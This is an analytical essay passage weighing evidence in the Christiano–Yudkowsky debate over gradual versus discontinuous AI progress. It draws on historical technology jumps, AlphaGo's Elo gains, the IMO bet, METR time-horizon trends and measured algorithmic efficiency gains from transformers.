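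Aluminium is a harder case for Christiano because every buyer cares about price, unlike the height of a tower. Sempere listed the processes that made the metal cheap among his examples of "cheap physics hacks". AI Impacts' *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* mentions the common claim that one of them, the Hall–Héroult process, made the price collapse in the 1880s, but the group never finished the case. Shah thought it was probably a relevant jump. Neither he nor Sempere said how many chemists had been looking for such a process, so it is still unclear whether thin investment explains it.

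Thin investment does not easily explain the jumps in rocketry. Sempere credited a new nozzle with raising rockets' efficiency from 2 to 64 percent, a cheap improvement of the kind Yudkowsky has in mind. He also listed the German V-2, which AI Impacts measured as a 120-year jump in altitude in 1942, though not as one of its ten large and robust events. The V-2 program cost about as much as the Manhattan Project, so investment in it was not thin. Christiano could answer that the spending itself had risen suddenly, and one commenter on Sempere's post recalled that this was true of several of AI Impacts' cases. His rule would then predict smooth progress only where spending also grows smoothly.

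Shah's sorting therefore cannot test the investment account. He set cases aside because of effort, and he judged the effort after he knew the outcome, which leaves room for drawing field boundaries to suit the result. A fair test would choose technologies at random, estimate the effort put into each, and only then look for jumps.

### Whether past technologies bear on AI

Rob Bensinger doubted that even a perfect count of past jumps would help. In the 2021 discussion with Christiano and colleagues, he returned to his example of a city-destroying bomb predicted in 1800 and asked how likely the first such bomb was to destroy the whole Earth. He thought one could settle that only by knowing the physics. He granted that a person in 1800 might have found some evidence that the Earth would survive, but only enough to suspect it.

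He thought AI was similar because people already know of one case of general intelligence, their own, and it took over the world. In his view, once someone knows this, the average technology is no longer a useful guide to AI.

Shah defended starting from a base rate with an example. Suppose a random sentence generator produces the claim that Alice, a stranger in the United States, has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. You can give this less than a 10 percent chance without knowing anything about her. If you then learn that she runs a haunted house every Halloween, you should raise that estimate a lot. Shah treated his 5 percent for AI as the same kind of starting estimate, and he stayed near it because he saw no reason to think the human brain was different in kind from existing neural networks.

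Richard Ngo suggested a narrower use for history. If past cases show that great leaps of insight are rare, then AGI is more likely to come by a path that doesn't need one. Bensinger answered that we still can't infer from this how powerful AGI would be on either path. That is true, but Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about how AGI will arrive, and the frequency of great insights is relevant to that.

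Holden Karnofsky objected that Bensinger's reasoning would apply equally to startups. Their success also depends on facts that outsiders don't know, so the same leniency would make every startup's claims credible. All he could say in AI's favor was that "General intelligence is 'different'". He thought there were good reasons, specific to AI, to believe it might take over the world, but he had not seen equally good reasons to expect a sudden jump. Bensinger's comparison with humans tries to supply one, and nothing like it applies to an ordinary startup. But the comparison shows only that general intelligence can have enormous effects, not whether weaker AI systems will have large effects first.

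David "davidad" Dalrymple, a mathematician and computer scientist, modeled the disagreement mathematically in a comment on the discussion. In his model, the state of the world changes partly at random, and its future depends on the past only through the present. The random process behind such a model, called a Lévy process, is the sum of three parts, which for a single quantity can be written X(t) = bt + σB(t) + J(t). These are drift, a steady movement at rate b; diffusion, a continuous random wobble of size σ; and J, a series of sudden jumps. Each side wants to know when the process will first cross some threshold, such as the arrival of transformative AI. In Dalrymple's account, gradualists think they could ignore the jumps without changing the answer much, while their opponents think they could ignore the diffusion. Diffusion can be predicted well from past data because it occurs in every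 stretch of the record. Rare jumps may not appear in the record at all. If one comes every 200 years on average, a 50-year record has a 78 percent chance of containing none. Researchers can get more data by pooling many technologies, as both surveys did, but this helps only if jumps in different fields have similar causes, and Dalrymple thought jumps were generally very different from one another. He suspected that Yudkowsky's real view includes both diffusion and jumps, which would explain how he can expect ordinary progress in most fields in most years and still expect AGI to break the trend.

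## Go programs and deep learning as tests of the two accounts

Go was the AI case that Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about most. In October 2015 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version that learned without human games, was far stronger. (The debaters usually called it AlphaZero, the name of a later program that also plays chess.) Yudkowsky included AlphaGo in his list of sudden advances, along with the atomic bomb. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump.

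### How far AlphaGo was ahead of trend

Katja Grace's 2013 study of chess, Go and several other problems found that earlier progress came mostly in small improvements, which formed a fairly smooth curve over the years. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) quotes the study, and Christiano also used it. He measured playing strength in Elo, a rating computed from game results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 percent against them.

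On 21 September 2021 he estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo a year. By DeepMind's figures, AlphaZero was about 3,200 Elo above the programs of 2012. At that rate, the gain was 16 years of progress in about 5, or 11 years ahead of schedule. He attributed at least two of those years to faster hardware during play, and noted that ratings from games between versions of the same program exaggerate differences at the top, so he lowered the figure to between seven and nine years. He later said that his best guess was probably 10, and agreed that this was much bigger than the 5 he had first suggested. Ten years is just enough for AI Impacts to call a jump moderate, although DeepMind made the gain over several versions.

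Christiano attributed the jump in Go to a large increase in effort. Individual programmers had set the state of the art, and then a large laboratory assigned a team of engineers to the problem and used far more computing power. He said a field doesn't need trillions of dollars of investment to prevent a similar jump, only enough that no newcomer can multiply the effort so easily.

Yudkowsky objected that someone could have searched in hindsight for a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable. Christiano had first measured progress in "stones", the handicap unit in Go, and Yudkowsky thought Elo was the obvious choice. Christiano replied that by a stone he meant a fixed amount of Elo, and that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014. Christiano had the stronger argument on this point, because the Elo calculation made the jump larger and he accepted the result.

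Yudkowsky's other objection, which is harder to answer, was that he did not remember anybody in AI announcing, a year before AlphaGo, that programs were about to beat professionals. Skilled forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20 percent chance against Lee Sedol, and Yudkowsky had not disagreed with them. Christiano said that an earlier paper on neural networks for Go had made the result easy to predict. Yudkowsky asked whether he had said so publicly at the time, and Christiano answered that he would have to search his old comments.

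Both men agree that few people had been working on Go. Yudkowsky said that other companies were spending billions on better software, but that no other team of about 15 people with similar hardware was building a system like AlphaGo. Christiano's rule explains the case if the field is Go programs rather than software in general. But nobody could have used the rule in 2014 to predict that a rich company was about to enter the field, and a forecaster who extended the smooth curve would have been wrong by about a decade.

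### AlphaFold 2 and EfficientZero

Yudkowsky also cited AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. He said it had shocked specialists even after the first AlphaFold surprised them, because only DeepMind knew how to combine so many known techniques in one system. Christiano answered that he didn't know how many people had been working on the problem, and guessed that the program's value was small. He would be surprised only if a research budget produced something worth far more than it cost, and even a tenfold return wouldn't surprise him in a case picked for its success. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, so Christiano probably underrated its scientific value, though the prize doesn't measure its financial value.

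Christiano's account did better on EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari video games from very little play. On 3 November 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that, if the reports were true, EfficientZero would falsify Christiano's view at the frontier of AI. It appeared to need 100,000 frames of play where DeepMind's MuZero had used 200 million. A commentator then estimated that a version of MuZero would have needed only about four times as much play as EfficientZero to match it. Christiano pointed out that the field had probably improved fourfold and then twofold in the two preceding steps, and DeepMind soon published a similar result of its own. Yudkowsky conceded the point but added that most weeks look smooth even in a world of sudden jumps, so Christiano should expect to win small points often while Yudkowsky won larger ones every year or two.

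### What the two men forecast in 2021

Christiano made many checkable forecasts, and the one about money has held up well. In 2021 he put AI research spending at about $10 billion a year and expected it to grow enormously. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI alone took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so its costs were about $21 billion, according to figures The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Much of that pays for serving customers, so it isn't directly comparable with a research budget. But if OpenAI counts as one AGI project, it is spending at an annual rate of more than $80 billion, well above the $50 billion that Yudkowsky had said would be weak evidence for Christiano's view.

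Christiano correctly predicted that revenue from coding assistants would grow, but it grew far faster than he expected. When he made the forecast, OpenAI had just released Codex, a model that writes code. He expected its revenue to start below $10 million a year and then double annually. At that rate, a product that earned $10 million in 2022 would have earned $80 million in 2025. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that its coding tool, Claude Code, had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue six months after its general release. Sales of one product can jump because customers switch from its rivals, so this doesn't show that coding tools suddenly became more useful. Yudkowsky had said only that he would have no right to be very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two years, though if he had to bet on a jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated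 product like Codex.

Christiano wrongly expected competitors to erode the markup of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, which he thought sold them at about ten times their cost. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, rose from about 65 percent in the year to January 2022 to 75 percent in the year to January 2025, according to its annual reports. This means that prices across the whole company rose from roughly three times direct cost to four times. Yudkowsky had remarked in 2021 that Nvidia's lead did not sound like the world Christiano described. Very large sums evidently don't guarantee that competitors will quickly close a gap, even when everybody can see the profit in doing so.

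Yudkowsky committed to far fewer forecasts. He told Christiano that he knew little about the period before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful, and that nobody can name beforehand where surprises will come from. He said that in 2015 he could not have predicted that Go in particular would break its trend, so he would have had to bet on a whole collection of trends. He did offer one weak prediction, that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a task to exceeding the best humans. He thought this had happened faster in Go than in chess. Christiano also expected the change to take years rather than decades in future, so a correct prediction would not distinguish their views. He objected that Yudkowsky could not accuse others of being caught off guard by events without saying in advance what should happen.

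Christiano and Yudkowsky found one disagreement they could quantify. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest of six difficult problems for high-school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an AI an 8 percent chance of winning a gold medal in at least one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as at least 16 percent. Christiano gave an AI only a 4 percent chance of solving the hardest problem.

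In 2024 Google's AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at the International Math Olympiad (IMO), according to *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In July 2025 experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five, just enough for gold. OpenAI said its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet access (quoted in Willison 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). A commenter on Christiano's post later reported that the prediction market on the question had resolved in favor of gold, with Christiano's confirmation.

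Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so he earned what Christiano called one bit of credit. Someone who had trusted both men equally should, on this evidence alone, now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Had no AI won gold, Christiano would have earned only an eighth of a bit. Christiano thought even these amounts might give the result too much weight in judging their views, because neither man had studied the question carefully. He also wrote beforehand that the bet would provide little evidence about smooth progress in crowded fields, since few people had worked on automated theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extend. Yet he expected that losing would raise his own estimate of a fast takeoff from 30 to 50 percent.

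The result was also a smaller jump than it looked. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any that AI had solved. Christiano would have won if the problem set had been slightly harder, even with the same models.

### A steeper curve since 2024

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measure of progress at the frontier. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by the hours a skilled human would need. In March 2025 METR reported a horizon of about one hour, which had been doubling every seven months. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest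 horizons of public models at 27 hours. *METR Time Horizons*, an earlier post on the group's data, had found the same rate, about tenfold growth a year. Its author expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as one new result at least ten years ahead of the earlier trend, so a faster rate alone is not one. Going from 1 hour to 27 hours takes about 4.8 doublings. That would have taken 33 months at the old rate but took about 20, so the frontier was roughly 13 months ahead of the March 2025 trend. This estimate is rough because METR had changed its tasks, but 13 months is far below ten years. Successive models also built up the lead gradually, which gave observers time to notice the faster rate.

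However, AI Impacts' yardstick is an easy test for gradual progress to pass in a field this fast. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, ten years of progress would multiply it more than 100,000-fold. A single model could make a leap that mattered a great deal for safety without coming close to counting as a discontinuity.

The speedup seems real. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found a clear acceleration in several measures. It coincided with the arrival in 2024 of *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem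 at length before answering. Epoch AI warned that the speedup may be weaker in fields where answers are harder to check than in programming and mathematics.

A curve that steepens as AI takes over research resembles the shrinking doubling times Christiano forecast in 2021. METR published a separate assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Its main finding, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. This fits a gradual handover, but it doesn't rule out the threshold Yudkowsky expects, because the nuclear pile in his analogy also gave off more and more neutrons before it went critical.

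One part of the recent record fits Yudkowsky's view better. Asked in 2021 what would persuade him that he was in Yudkowsky's world, Christiano named a large mismatch between what AI looks technically able to do and what it actually does. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on METR's measure with data on the work AI does inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. But Christiano had also mentioned AI that looks very smart while adding little value, which is hard to reconcile with the tens of billions of dollars a year that companies earn from AI.

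### Where gains in algorithms come from

Capabilities can rise smoothly even when a few large ideas contribute much of the progress, because developers also spend more on computing power every year. On 21 September 2021 the two men discussed the most famous candidate for such an idea, the *transformer*, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. It compares all the words in a passage with one another, whereas the older LSTM network reads them in sequence and carries a memory forward. Yudkowsky had suggested that transformers were the key to predicting text. Christiano thought a carefully adjusted LSTM was only about three times less efficient, and that with further adjustment it might keep up for longer. Yudkowsky doubted the figure, though he had not examined it.

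Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They measured how much less computing a new method needs to match an old one. If a transformer trained with one unit of computing does as well as an LSTM trained with ten, the gain is tenfold. They first changed the components of a small transformer one at a time. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. The measured total gain over an LSTM was 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the individual gains.

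They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, up to about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher one, and they estimated it at 77-fold for 2017 computing budgets. By contrast, the improvements made to transformers after 2017 gave about the same gain at every size. Extending the curves to 2023 budgets, they estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold.

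| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

Two changes, only one of them architectural, account for 88 percent of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. This strongly supports Yudkowsky's belief that single ideas can matter enormously, and it makes Christiano's threefold estimate look much too low.

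The evidence has weaknesses. The largest figures come from extrapolating results on small networks to compute budgets hundreds of thousands of times larger. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that more careful tuning might have improved the LSTMs, a concern Christiano had already raised. They ran no experiments on training data. An earlier estimate put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000 times, and the improvements they list leave a factor of 6.5 of that unexplained. Another researcher, however, thinks the earlier estimate is about ten times too high.

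Even if the figures are right, the transformer's gain reached 352-fold only as developers spent more on computing, which is the pattern Christiano expects of innovations. The years after 2017 also fit his picture of many minor improvements. But the same finding shows how a field could overlook an important idea, because one whose benefits appear only at large scale may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in the small experiments that most researchers can afford. Although the transformer was public in 2017, nobody could yet have measured the gain it would bring at the scale of 2023.

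At least one more large step came after 2023, where the study stops. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the gain from reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training computation. Christiano had said in 2021 that a change as good as making a model ten times larger would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky, then added that he might expect one such change in any important area. A model ten times larger also needs about ten times the data, and so about a hundred times the computation, so by this estimate reasoning was a smaller gain than the one Christiano described. It was also mainly a change in training. Yudkowsky had expected that models would need a major architectural innovation before they lost their apparent lack of understanding, while Christiano thought that larger networks and perhaps a different training objective would be enough.

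The dependence on scale also limits what a sudden insight could do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise AI's capabilities only as long as there is enough computing power to exploit them. If AI researchers suddenly produced much better algorithms, companies would have to build new data centers before capabilities could rise. That would slow a foom, but less so if companies had already built more computing power than their current methods could use well.

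A recent result on matrix multiplication, a basic operation in computing, can fit both accounts. The number of steps needed to multiply two large n-by-n tables of numbers grows as n raised to some exponent, and mathematicians had spent decades trying to lower it. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25, as Andreas Maier described in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The best known value had fallen only from about 2.3755 in 1990 to 2.3713 in 2024, or 0.00012 a year. By a straight-line estimate that is not Maier's, the remaining drop of 0.121 would have taken about 1,000 years. Yudkowsky can say that experts spent decades refining known methods while a far better one remained undiscovered. Christiano can reply that only a small group of theorists had worked on the exponent, that the methods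 with the lowest exponents had been useless in practice, and that a company with vast resources then entered the field, as DeepMind had done in Go.
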